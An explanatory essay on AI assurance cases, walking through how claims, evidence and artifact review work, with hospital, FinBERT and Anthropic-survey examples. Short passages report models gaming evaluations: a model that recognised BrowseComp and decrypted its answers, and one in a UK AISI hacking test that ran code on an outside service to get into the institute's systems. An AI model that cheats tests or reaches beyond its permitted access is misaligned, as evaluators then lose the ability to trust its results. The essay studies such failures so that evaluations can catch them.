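# Producing and reviewing the evidence that justifies trust in AI systems

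## Assurance cases and justified trust

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when it argues that the system is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, mostly for regulators to examine. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI developers have been working out how to write them for AI. Most people who depend on a complicated system cannot look inside it, so they need someone to produce evidence about it and someone else who can check that evidence.

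### Trust and the information gap

A doctor trusts a piece of software if she relies on it, and the software is trustworthy if it deserves her reliance. People who trust a system that does not deserve it have misplaced their trust and risk harm when it fails, while people who refuse a trustworthy system lose its benefits. This mismatch between trust and trustworthiness is central to *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body. CDEI uses the term "justified trust" for trust in a system that deserves it.

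Taken literally, that definition includes lucky guesses, since a patient who trusts a sound system on a hunch meets both conditions. Justified trust should instead mean reliance on a system based on evidence that the relying person, or someone acting for them, could examine. The evidence can be open to a representative instead because few patients will ever read a test report. Haugen (2025), in *Building Confidence*, is similarly strict, holding that a person who is very confident for the wrong reasons does not have knowledge. Haugen, who works at the assurance company DNV, also distinguishes confidence from trust. A system can merit confidence by demonstrating capability, while people have to earn trust over time through their conduct. Buyers of AI often have only a supplier's reputation to go on, which is a basis for trust in the supplier rather than confidence in the system.

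The developer of an AI system knows what data went into it, which tests it failed and which weaknesses remain unfixed, while the user sees one output at a time. CDEI divides the work of closing this gap into two problems. The information problem is to find out reliably whether the system is trustworthy, and the communication problem is to get the findings to the people who need them in a form they can use. A developer who keeps excellent test results private has solved the information problem but not the communication problem. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) similarly divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating.

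The word "assurance" comes from accounting, where it involves three parties: one responsible for the accounts, a practitioner who examines them and a user who relies on the result. AI assurance does not always involve three separate parties. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts firms that develop AI among those who can carry out assurance, so a company may well be producing the evidence about its own product.

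### From oil platforms to frontier AI

On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, believed that night staff had caused a gas leak by restarting a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing (Hansard, 19 December 1990). Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly, and the authorities had successfully prosecuted Occidental, the operator, over some of the deficiencies. But the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told MPs that Cullen had found Occidental's senior managers "too easily satisfied" about safety and the inspection system too little focused on auditing how the company managed it (Hansard, 12 November 1990). Cullen made 106 recommendations, chiefly that each operator write a safety case for its own installation and that the regulator review it continuously.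 Under regulations introduced in 1992, nobody could lawfully operate an installation on the UK continental shelf after 30 November 1995 unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its safety case (HSE, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

The nuclear industry used safety cases before Cullen made them famous. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the requirement to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the British nuclear legislation of 1959 and 1965. Railways followed in 1994, during privatisation. Aviation adopted safety cases only in part. They are common in air traffic management, but aircraft certification, where accident rates are extremely low, does without them. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) took up the idea in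 2024 for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) set out what such a case would contain and who would review it. Critics were still objecting to the proposal in 2026.

Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, give several reasons for a regulator to ask for an argument instead of writing detailed rules. An operator who has followed every rule has done its legal duty, so if an accident happens anyway, the blame falls on the rules and whoever wrote them. Rules also distil past experience, so they go out of date when the technology changes. The paper's slogan for a safety case is "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried". Haugen observes that engineers often treat compliance with an international standard as sufficient justification, since a standard should reflect good industry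 practice. For AI there may be no such practice yet, in which case the justification has to go deeper than compliance.

### The parts of a case

A hypothetical hospital receives thousands of letters a month about its patients, from family doctors and other hospitals, and buys an AI system that condenses each letter to a few lines. Clinic doctors read the summary first and, on busy days, read nothing else. If a letter mentions a penicillin allergy and the summary leaves it out, a doctor may prescribe penicillin. The hospital cannot inspect the model, so its safety team writes an assurance case before the clinics start to use the system. This task is realistic. Sujan and colleagues reported in 2016 that the health service in England already required a clinical safety case from makers and operators of health informatics products.

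A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false and that the case is meant to support. The team's top claim is that a summary omits a recorded allergy in fewer than 1 letter in 1,000.

Context defines what those words cover. The team limits the claim to typed letters in English, one named version of the software, and allergies stated in the letter's text. It also decides to count only letters that record at least one allergy, which makes the claim much stricter. If one letter in ten records an allergy, an omission is possible in only 1,000 of every 10,000 letters. A limit of 1 in 1,000 across all 10,000 letters would then allow nine omissions, which is nearly 1 in 100 for the patients at risk.

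The strategy is the reasoning that connects the top claim to smaller ones. The team argues from a sample of letters to all the letters the clinics will receive, and that takes three sub-claims, each with its own evidence:

- The sample resembles the letters that the clinics receive. The evidence is a sampling record that compares senders, specialties and lengths.
- On the sample, the omission rate is low enough, given the sample's size, to support the limit of 1 in 1,000. The evidence is a comparison report by two pharmacists who read every letter against its summary.
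- The clinics run the same version and settings that the pharmacists tested. The evidence is a configuration log.

The team also writes down its assumption that the pharmacists notice every allergy in the letters they read. An assumption is a statement the team relies on without supporting it.

This assurance case covers one property and falls well short of a safety case. It does not establish whether the system invents allergies or gets doses wrong, and it offers no protection to a patient whose family doctor never recorded the allergy.

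Assurance cases for frontier AI have the same structure, but their claims are much harder to support. Buhl and colleagues name four components (scope, objectives, arguments and evidence) and presume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. In their illustrative sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Nobody can count such events in a sample, as the pharmacists count missing allergies, so the sketch relies on an inability argument. Experts define dangerous capabilities as red lines, testers look for signs that the system crosses them, and the developer concludes that a system below the lines could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The case depends heavily on the reasoning that connects red lines to harm, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not vouch for a case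 built this way.

Two notations are commonly used to draw assurance cases. Researchers at the University of York began developing Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club now maintains its definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The London firm Adelard developed the other and describes it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. Both resemble a scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958, in which a "warrant" links evidence to a claim.

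| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim and sub-claims | Goals, in rectangles | Claim nodes |
| Strategy | A parallelogram between a goal and its sub-goals | An argument node, which the writer may leave out if the step is obvious |
| Evidence | A solution: a circle that holds a reference to the evidence | An evidence node that summarises the report and links to it |
| Context | A separate box with rounded ends | Text inside the claim node |
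| Assumption | An oval marked "A" | Narrative text |

In GSN, the hospital's case is a rectangle at the top with a context box beside it, a parallelogram below, three rectangles below that and a circle under each. Solid-headed arrows mean "supported by", and hollow-headed ones mean "in the context of". The support arrows may never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A CAE drawing has fewer kinds of symbol and more prose. Bloomfield and Bishop defend this by arguing that context and assumptions are often too rich for a diagram.

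The solid arrows under the hospital's top claim represent the further claim that the three sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish it. The diagram makes this claim visible, so a reader can challenge it. However, a well-formed case can still be badly reasoned. SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and the international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, sets requirements for their structure and contents but not for the quality of those contents.

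### From artifact to evidence

An artifact is any record that people make while building, testing or running a system, such as a test report, a log, a survey or a model card (the developer's short description of a model and its test results). An artifact becomes evidence when someone cites it to support a claim. ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, from the UK's data protection regulator, similarly defines evidence as the artefacts and documentation that support a case's claims. Citing an artifact doesn't change its contents, but it adds a judgment that the artifact supports a particular claim, and that judgment can be wrong.

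Suppose the hospital's supplier sends a model card, a security certificate and a survey in which doctors praise the summaries. The survey may be good evidence that doctors find the summaries useful, but it is not evidence about missing allergies, because a doctor who reads only the summary cannot notice what it leaves out. Established industries also make the mistake of collecting documents without explaining what they show. Sujan and colleagues found that some people in the car industry treated the safety case as a repository for whatever documents the safety process had generated, while others insisted on an argument showing how those documents related to the remaining risk.

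Buhl and colleagues describe three stages for a safety case: the developer produces it, somebody reviews it, and decision-makers receive it. A single piece of evidence goes through more stages, as the pharmacists' comparison report illustrates.

1. Production. The pharmacists read letters against summaries and log each missing allergy, with the claim already in front of them.
2. Artifact review. A checker decides whether the case may cite the report, for which claim and with what limits. If the pharmacists tested last year's version of the software, the report cannot directly support a claim about this year's.
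3. Weighing. The team judges how strongly the report supports the claim. If the sample held only 500 letters, a system that fails twice as often as the claim allows would still have better than a one-in-three chance of showing no omissions at all. With some models the team must also consider evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its test behaviour a poor guide to its behaviour in use.
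4. Internal challenge. Colleagues look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step that links them, and may assemble a counter-case, a structured argument with evidence that the case fails to establish its claim. A defeater that nobody has removed becomes a residual doubt once a named person accepts it and gives reasons.
5. Independent review. People outside the hospital examine the whole case, the report included.
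6. Outside objections. A patient complains that a summary dropped her latex allergy, or a clinic secretary points out that many letters arrive as scans, which the sample left out.
7. Monitoring. Once the clinics use the system, staff track a safety performance indicator, a quantity with a threshold that shows whether a particular claim still holds. Theirs is the omission rate in a monthly spot check. They also fix re-evaluation triggers in advance, conditions that force them to reopen the case, such as a new version of the model.

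A checker has to review the log from the spot check, like any other artifact, before the team can cite it as proof that the claim still holds.

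## Producing evidence for a stated claim

### From a goal to a claim that evidence could refute

Suppose the hospital's managers want a second assurance, that the letter summaries treat patients fairly. No test could refute that, because anyone who dislikes the result can choose another meaning of "fairly". The safety team therefore rewrites the goal as a specific claim: on typed English letters, at the clinics' settings, version 4.2 of the software leaves out a follow-up appointment at most one percentage point more often for patients who need an interpreter than for other patients. A gap of three points in a large sample would refute this claim.

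The new claim specifies a version, a context, a measure and a threshold. If the team leaves any of them out, the supplier can explain away a bad result. Besides the type of letter, the context includes how the model is accessed, its auxiliary tools and settings such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other AI systems with bodies, also calls for stating which changes would require the team to validate the claim again.

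In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), Tate, of the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, proposes replacing general calls for trust with a finite list of claims, each tied to the stakeholders who need it and the confidence they require. A regulator protecting the public may demand more confidence than a manufacturer, so a test that satisfies the manufacturer may not satisfy the regulator.

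Data alone cannot determine where to set the threshold. *AI Safety Assurance*, an online guide that accompanies the Alan Turing Institute's work on fairness, compares the problem with lateness. Everyone agrees on what time it is, but what counts as late depends on the situation. An office meeting might allow three minutes' grace, while a friend waiting outdoors might allow fifteen.

Defining a claim's terms can be a large part of the work. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, describe an assurance case for a digital twin of UK airspace, a simulation that mirrors real air traffic. Their top claim is that the twin has "sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses". Nobody could test that claim as worded, so they define six of its terms. They limit the airspace to the part that London Area Control manages between 19,500 and 66,000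 feet, and include military and police flights only where they affect civil traffic. They limit the intended use to training and testing AI agents for air traffic control. For accuracy, they need a metric and a threshold, and must decide whether to compare averages or whole distributions.

A team that sees its results before fixing its methods and decision rules can drop a fairness measure it failed or set the threshold just beyond the observed gap, without readers of the final report knowing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators publicly register their hypotheses, methods and decision rules after they build an evaluation and before they run it. The temptation to adjust an experiment after seeing the results is stronger with AI because another run takes so little effort. A researcher may try fifteen prompts before settling on one, which *Preregistration for Experiments with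 AI Agents* (2026) accepts as often legitimate, provided the researcher discloses it. If a second model scores the answers, the researcher should also fix that model's version and instructions in advance.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A test result shows how one version of a system behaved on particular inputs. Any broader conclusion depends on how closely those inputs resemble the ones the system receives in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, prompts in the collections had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A model could pass such a benchmark and still fail on much of what ordinary users ask. The comparison does not show whether the prompts resemble real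 attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check.

Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave. If they can reproduce a harmful output, the system is capable of it. If they fail, the system may be safe, or the red-teamers may not be skilled enough to find the problem. Kaur proposes a positive control, in which the red team runs the same attack on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and reports how often the attack succeeds. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none publish the success rate.

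A formal proof can cover every input within its assumptions, which testing cannot do for a sizeable system. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) adds that a prover may not need access to the training data, which helps when the data are private. However, a proof holds only for the current state of the model, and the paper describes the methods as hard to scale. A proof of fairness is also only as good as the definition of fairness it uses. A hospital could prove that its model ignores the field for a patient's language, yet the model could still write poor summaries of letters from clinics where many patients need interpreters.

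Developers write model cards, data cards and use case cards in standard formats. Google's format for a model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors such as demographic groups, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. A data card records who funded a dataset, whom it describes, how and where people collected and labelled it, how well it represents sensitive groups and what its makers intended it for. The use case card, which Hupont and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a diagram of the people and tasks involved and a table that gives details such as the system's intended purpose, its application areas and whether it is a safety component.

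Cards are good evidence of what a developer declared, but they do little to show that the declaration is true. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) observes that they mostly describe how a system is configured, rather than what happened to individual samples as they passed through it. For example, the hospital's supplier could truthfully write on a data card that it had removed duplicate letters, but nobody could tell from the card whether the filter had also removed every letter from one clinic.

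Process records can supply some of that history. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) presents a tool that runs alongside a training script and logs the library functions it calls, the software and hardware it uses, and cryptographic fingerprints of the data and the finished model. Since any change to a file changes its fingerprint, a reviewer can check that the model under test is the one that came out of training. However, the fingerprints do not show whether the dataset was well chosen. Similarly, Keane and colleagues have "bounded confidence" in the integrity of data from existing air traffic systems because those systems have known assurance, but they do not treat that assurance as evidence that the data are complete.

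Surveys and workshops are evidence of what people think and how they work. A survey could establish how many of the hospital's clinic doctors open the original letter, which no test of the software would reveal. Opinions about whether a system is correct are harder to use. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a project the department funded at King's College London to improve a model that predicts cardiac arrest. At a workshop, clinicians agreed with the improved model in about 90% of test cases. This supports a claim that clinicians find the model's predictions plausible. It is weaker support for a claim that the predictions are right, because the same project had found gender disparities in how hospitals identified cardiac arrest, and clinicians may share the biases in hospital records.

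Records of a system's use show what happens once people rely on it, but they come too late to inform the decision to introduce it. Tate gives the example of AI for reading medical images, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs in clinics without improving detection.

### The Turing Institute's two-stage method

Most development teams already have some of this evidence before anyone writes an assurance case. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, designed a method for reusing it to support claims about fairness.

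The first stage takes place while a team is still planning what the system must do. Developers, domain experts, compliance staff and other stakeholders agree on a goal and its context, then divide the goal into sub-claims, called property claims. They work down through four levels: the stage of development, the component, the assessment and its implications. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues say this is often the hardest step because it requires people with different jobs to discuss what could go wrong. The group can draw its case on the Alan Turing Institute's open-source Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform. The institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes how users can comment on single elements of a diagram and adapt cases that other teams have shared.

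In the second stage, software called FAID (Fair AI Development) gathers evidence from model, data and use case cards and from test logs. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues found that the model card format had no place for results by subgroup, so they designed a separate fairness log, with one file for each experiment.

| Section of the log | Fields |
|---|---|
| General information | The context of the experiment |
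| Data | Sample details, profiles of the variables, sensitive characteristics such as race or gender, and which features are nominal (categories) or continuous |
| Model | Name |
| Sample data | Counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives |
| Bias metrics | For each group: name, description and label. For each metric within the group: name, description, value, threshold, whether bigger is better, label, notes and subgroup parameters |

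The tool's documentation, FAID's *Fairness Reporting*, also has entries for preprocessing, data augmentation and post-processing. Each value appears next to its threshold, so a program can compare the two and report a pass or a fail. But there is no separate field for when or why the team chose the threshold, so a team could choose it after seeing the value and still fill in the form truthfully. The team could easily put the date and reason in the notes, or save the log with its thresholds in a version-controlled repository before the test.

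Problems go into a risk register, which has four kinds of entry: risks that might arise, assumptions, issues that already exist and dependencies on outside factors or tasks. *System Transparency Artefacts*, another part of the documentation, calls for the team to give every entry an owner, a planned action and a link to an issue on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. A GitHub issue is an item on a shared task list that stays open until somebody closes it. The team can then track a fairness risk in the same list as software bugs, and the person who fixes it can attach the new test result. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues were still automating the transfer from register to GitHub when they published. A reviewer still has to read the attached result, because somebody can close an issue without fixing the problem.

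### The finance case

Sabuncuoglu and colleagues demonstrate the method on FinBERT, a language model that labels financial text as positive, negative or neutral. Investors use these labels as signals, so a model that labels news from rich countries too favourably could divert money from poor ones. The team's goal was sentiment analysis that is fair to both the Global South and the Global North, and they used a United Nations definition to separate the two. They organised the argument around group fairness, which compares results between groups, and individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar cases. They wrote eight property claims under these two categories.

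The test data were 26,961 items from a public dataset of Indian financial news, split equally among three classes. The dataset's documentation lacked key information about how the items were collected and how representative they were. The team tried to fill part of this gap with a name-recognition program, which found 5,622 items that mention organisations or countries.

FinBERT's accuracy on the Indian news was 0.57. Its developers had reported 0.88 on their own data, and random guessing among three equal classes would score about 0.33. The team also compared the North and South groups on three standard measures. Demographic parity compares how often the model gives each group a particular label. Equal opportunity compares how often it gives the label to items that deserve it, and equalised odds also compares false alarms. The team found no significant difference on any measure in real news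 or in synthetic data, which DSIT describes as thousands of country-specific financial statements.

This is weak evidence of fairness. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues give no values, group sizes or thresholds for the three measures, so a reader cannot rule out a large gap that the test was too small to detect. *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* also warns that a system can be fair on average without being fair in the contexts that matter. The fall in accuracy from 0.88 may even be evidence of unfairness. If it happened because FinBERT performs worse on Indian news, that is a regional disparity of the kind the team was looking for. But it might instead come from differences in how people selected or labelled the two datasets. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have needed news from the Global North with labels assigned in the same way.

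In the last experiment the team altered single words and sentences. One news item reported that new car registrations had fallen 97 percent in a month, in line with falls across Europe. It was labelled negative, but FinBERT classified it as positive with 100% confidence. Based on an estimate of each phrase's contribution to the prediction, "across Europe" appeared to have pushed the answer towards positive, which might have meant that the model was biased towards Europe. The answer stayed positive when the team replaced "Europe" with other regions, such as Asia and Africa. Removing the sentence about 1.68 million expected registrations turned it negative. Moving the final sentence, a positive remark about strong car markets, to the start cut the positive score to 0.75.

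The team concluded that the model was unreliable rather than unfair, and flagged the problem in the risk register. That seems right for this item, but it does not rule out unfairness on other items or other kinds of bias. *Interpretability tools for improving fairness and equity*, the project's own account of these tests, leaves for future work the question of whether FinBERT favours large companies over small ones or some industries over others.

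The experiments cover the eight property claims very unevenly.

| Property claim | Evidence from the finance case |
|---|---|
| The data include varied news sources from both South and North | Little: the name search describes one set of Indian news |
| The training data contain diverse viewpoints | None |
| Analysts and regulators can understand and validate the signals | Little: the researchers examined a prediction, but no analyst or regulator tried to |
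| The signals are fair and accurate across regions | Mixed: the group measures give weak support for fairness, and 0.57 counts against accuracy |
| Confidence scores let users judge reliability | Against: the scores exist, but a wrong answer got 100% |
| The system produces transparency artefacts, such as interpretability reports | Some: the experiments produced logs and explanations |
| The system complies with financial regulations | None |
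| Analysts, regulators and other stakeholders give feedback | None |

None of the team's eight claims specifies a version or a threshold, so there is no way to tell whether an accuracy of 0.57 is good enough. If the team had claimed in advance that FinBERT would be at most five points less accurate on Indian news than on comparable American news, it would have noticed immediately that it had no comparable American news.

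### Limits and later use

The finance case is a walkthrough by the method's developers, who wrote the claims, ran the tests and interpreted the results. They do not report that a mixed group of stakeholders set the goals, which is the method's first stage. The case is therefore a better demonstration of collecting evidence than of deciding what to collect.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes system cards that software fills in from model registries, data catalogues and issue trackers each time developers build and deploy a system. This keeps the cards current and makes missing entries easy to spot. But software can copy only what somebody recorded, so better software would not have repaired the Indian dataset. The team could learn from the name search what the articles mention, but not how the compiler chose them or who decided which were positive. To find that out, the team would have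 to ask the compiler or collect and label a new set.

There is little sign that others have adopted the tool. The team mentions "early uptake" of its approaches in DSIT's December 2025 report but names no users. *Justified Trust in AI Fairness Assessment using Existing Metadata Entities*, a companion paper, adds a workshop with industry professionals and a worked example in credit risk. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the front page of the GitHub repository that Sabuncuoglu and colleagues give for the tool. According to that copy, the repository is now archived and unmaintained, and it directs readers to the TEA platform.

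The platform has had more use. *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* (Burr, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) presented case studies from the British Antarctic Survey and a project on digital twins of the heart and circulation. Keane and colleagues (2026) later used the platform to structure their argument about the airspace twin. They describe their case as a map of the evidence they must generate and the thresholds it must meet, and do not yet claim to have assured the twin. Burr is also a co-author of that work, so it is not an independent trial of the platform, and nobody appears to have published an independent trial of FAID.

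## Checking an artifact before a claim cites it

The hospital's two pharmacists have finished their comparison report. They read 4,000 typed letters that record an allergy and found no summary that left it out. Before the safety team cites the report, somebody who took no part in the test should decide whether the case may cite it, for which claim and with what limits. Judging how strongly the report supports the claim is a separate step, worth taking only if the report is what it appears to be. The team might later express that strength as a likelihood ratio.

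### Five questions for the checker

1. Is this the system version and configuration that the claim is about?
2. Does the test measure what the claim says?
3. Did the team run the test as described, and count failed runs and grading errors?
4. Is the report complete and fair?
5. Is the result still current?

To match the report to the claim, the checker needs the report's provenance, the record of who made it, when, and from which software and data. The pharmacists wrote "version 4.2" on the cover, but a name may not reveal differences that matter, so the checker compares the fingerprints of the model and settings they tested with those in the clinics' configuration log. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes one model that the company released under two names. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos,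 which only vetted users can reach directly, has looser ones. A test of how often Mythos helps with dangerous biology requests is therefore weak evidence of how often Fable does.

Whether a test measures the right thing depends partly on coverage, meaning how much of the claim's context the test reached. If the sample contains no letters about children, the report cannot support a claim about the children's clinic. A test can also cover the right context but measure the wrong ability. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, but some of its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers, so getting those questions right was not evidence of skill at searching.

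Counting failed runs can reverse a result. Suppose the hospital's log shows that the software stopped partway through 20 further summaries, and that the pharmacists left these out of their count. If five of them broke off before mentioning an allergy, the omission rate would be 5 in 4,020, or about 1.2 in 1,000, which is over the limit. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that its staff accidentally misconfigured a test of hacking ability so that nobody could solve it. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's test systems, and set off a security alert. In a table of scores, that run could have looked like an ordinary failure to solve the task. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to tests that software grades automatically, makes debugging the test a separate step.

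Graders make mistakes too. The hospital's case depends on the pharmacists noticing every omitted allergy, and the checker can test this by slipping 50 summaries with known omissions into the pile. If the pharmacists catch only 40, they probably missed about a fifth of any real omissions. UK AISI similarly compared its automated cheating monitor with examples that people had identified. Since the monitor may still miss some cheating, the institute treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

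The checker should also ask whether the result is reproducible, meaning that another person could repeat the test from the records and get a similar answer. An identical answer is usually too much to expect from a language model, because it may summarize the same letter slightly differently each time.

Whether a test result still applies depends more on what has changed since the test than on its age. A two-year-old result may still hold if the software and the letters are the same. If the supplier updated the model yesterday, even last week's result may be useless. New information can also weaken an old result even if the system hasn't changed. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

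### What a published report lets others check

The hospital's checker can ask for the log, but outsiders usually have only what the developer publishes, so it is harder for them to judge whether the reporting is complete and fair. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, advises evaluators to state what an evaluation is for and which uses it should inform, and to document their metrics, datasets and protocols.

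In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard that developers can use as a checklist when they describe an evaluation. Its first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed and colleagues, 2025) applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports then available, so the comparison covers the industry's better reporting. STREAM measures how fully a developer describes a test, so a poor test described thoroughly could still score well.

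Some details should stay private because they would help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an industry proposal, puts key findings, public benchmark results and a study's limitations in a public tier. In-depth methods go to trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay in a private tier. The public therefore cannot repeat the most sensitive tests and has to rely on a reviewer who has seen the restricted material.

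A reviewer's independence matters a good deal. A person is independent of an artifact if they did not produce it and do not gain from a particular result. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and has published some of its assessments independently of the developers. Independence comes in degrees, and a supplier's own test can be sound, but the checker should ask for more of the raw records when the people who ran the test wanted it to pass.

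### The decision and its record

In CAE, one of the two notations for drawing assurance cases, a document enters the argument through a step called evidence incorporation, which separates what somebody measured from what somebody infers. For example, "Two pharmacists found no missing allergy in 4,000 summaries from version 4.2" is a measurement, while "The software omits an allergy in fewer than 1 letter in 1,000" is an inference. The writer cites the document as support for the measurement and needs a further argument to reach the inference. Artifact review checks whether the statement of the measurement is accurate and relevant, and a checker who finds only the inference should send it back.

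People who write safety cases for AI have no common vocabulary for this. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examine how people currently build such cases and find that, without standard categories, terms are inconsistent and claims can't be compared. For example, one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. They propose templates with quality criteria for evidence, including traceability and sufficiency. However, they define evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts and leads directly to a claim, which again fails to separate the measurement from the inference.

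The checker can reach one of four decisions.

| Decision | When it applies | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The artifact passes on all five questions | The configuration log matches the software in the clinics |
| Accept with limits | The artifact supports a narrower claim | The sample held no letters about children, so the report counts for adult clinics only |
| Repeat | The test was suitable, but somebody ran or recorded it badly | The pharmacists left out the summaries that stopped partway |
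| Reject | Even a perfect version could not support this claim | The team cites a survey of doctors' satisfaction as evidence about missing allergies |

A named person who is not responsible for the launch date should make the decision. In the hospital, this could be a pharmacist from another site, with a statistician's help. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties verify that evidence is authentic, using software they call a validator. That suits a finished case, but by then the team may have based half its argument on a bad report.

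The record should contain the artifact's fingerprint, the exact wording of the claim, the answers to the five questions, the decision with any limits, and a name and date. The limits have to appear wherever the case cites the report, or the next writer will use the report as evidence about children. The record should also include rejected and repeated tests, because otherwise the team could run the comparison three times and submit only the best result.

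### Anthropic's survey of sixteen staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. Most of its autonomy tests were no longer useful because the model scored too close to the top, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it.

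METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is effectively a post-publication artifact review of the survey.

Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but five of the sixteen had at first given an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic sent those five direct messages and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of them never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR suggested that it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

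"Below 50%" was also the lowest answer available, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was one in a thousand. All fifteen could have believed the chance was 40%, which isn't very low, and the survey results would have been the same.

METR graded each problem by how much it mattered. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. The last column is a judgment about which problems a checker could have found before Anthropic published.

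| Problem | METR's grade | Could an earlier artifact review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | Yes, from the questionnaire |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant | Yes, by comparing the summary with the responses |
| The report dropped the word "modest" from the question | Minor | Yes, in the same way |
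| The survey's title and opening said it would help rule a risk level in or out, and a table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" | Minor | Yes, from the questionnaire |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Yes, from the record of follow-ups |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Yes |
| People may be poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant | Perhaps, if the checker knew the research |
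| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research is an early proxy for other fields | Significant | No, this concerns the argument |
| AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it | Significant | No, this also concerns the argument |

Most of these checks need only the questionnaire and a list of responses, and would take an afternoon. The "below 50%" option was the most damaging mistake, and a checker who read the questionnaire before it went out could have fixed it by adding a line. Anthropic had an internal review of the report, which it shared with METR, but it is unclear whether those reviewers compared the summary with individual responses.

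METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence inadequate to establish this. Readers could not tell from the survey that Anthropic's conclusion was right. METR relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

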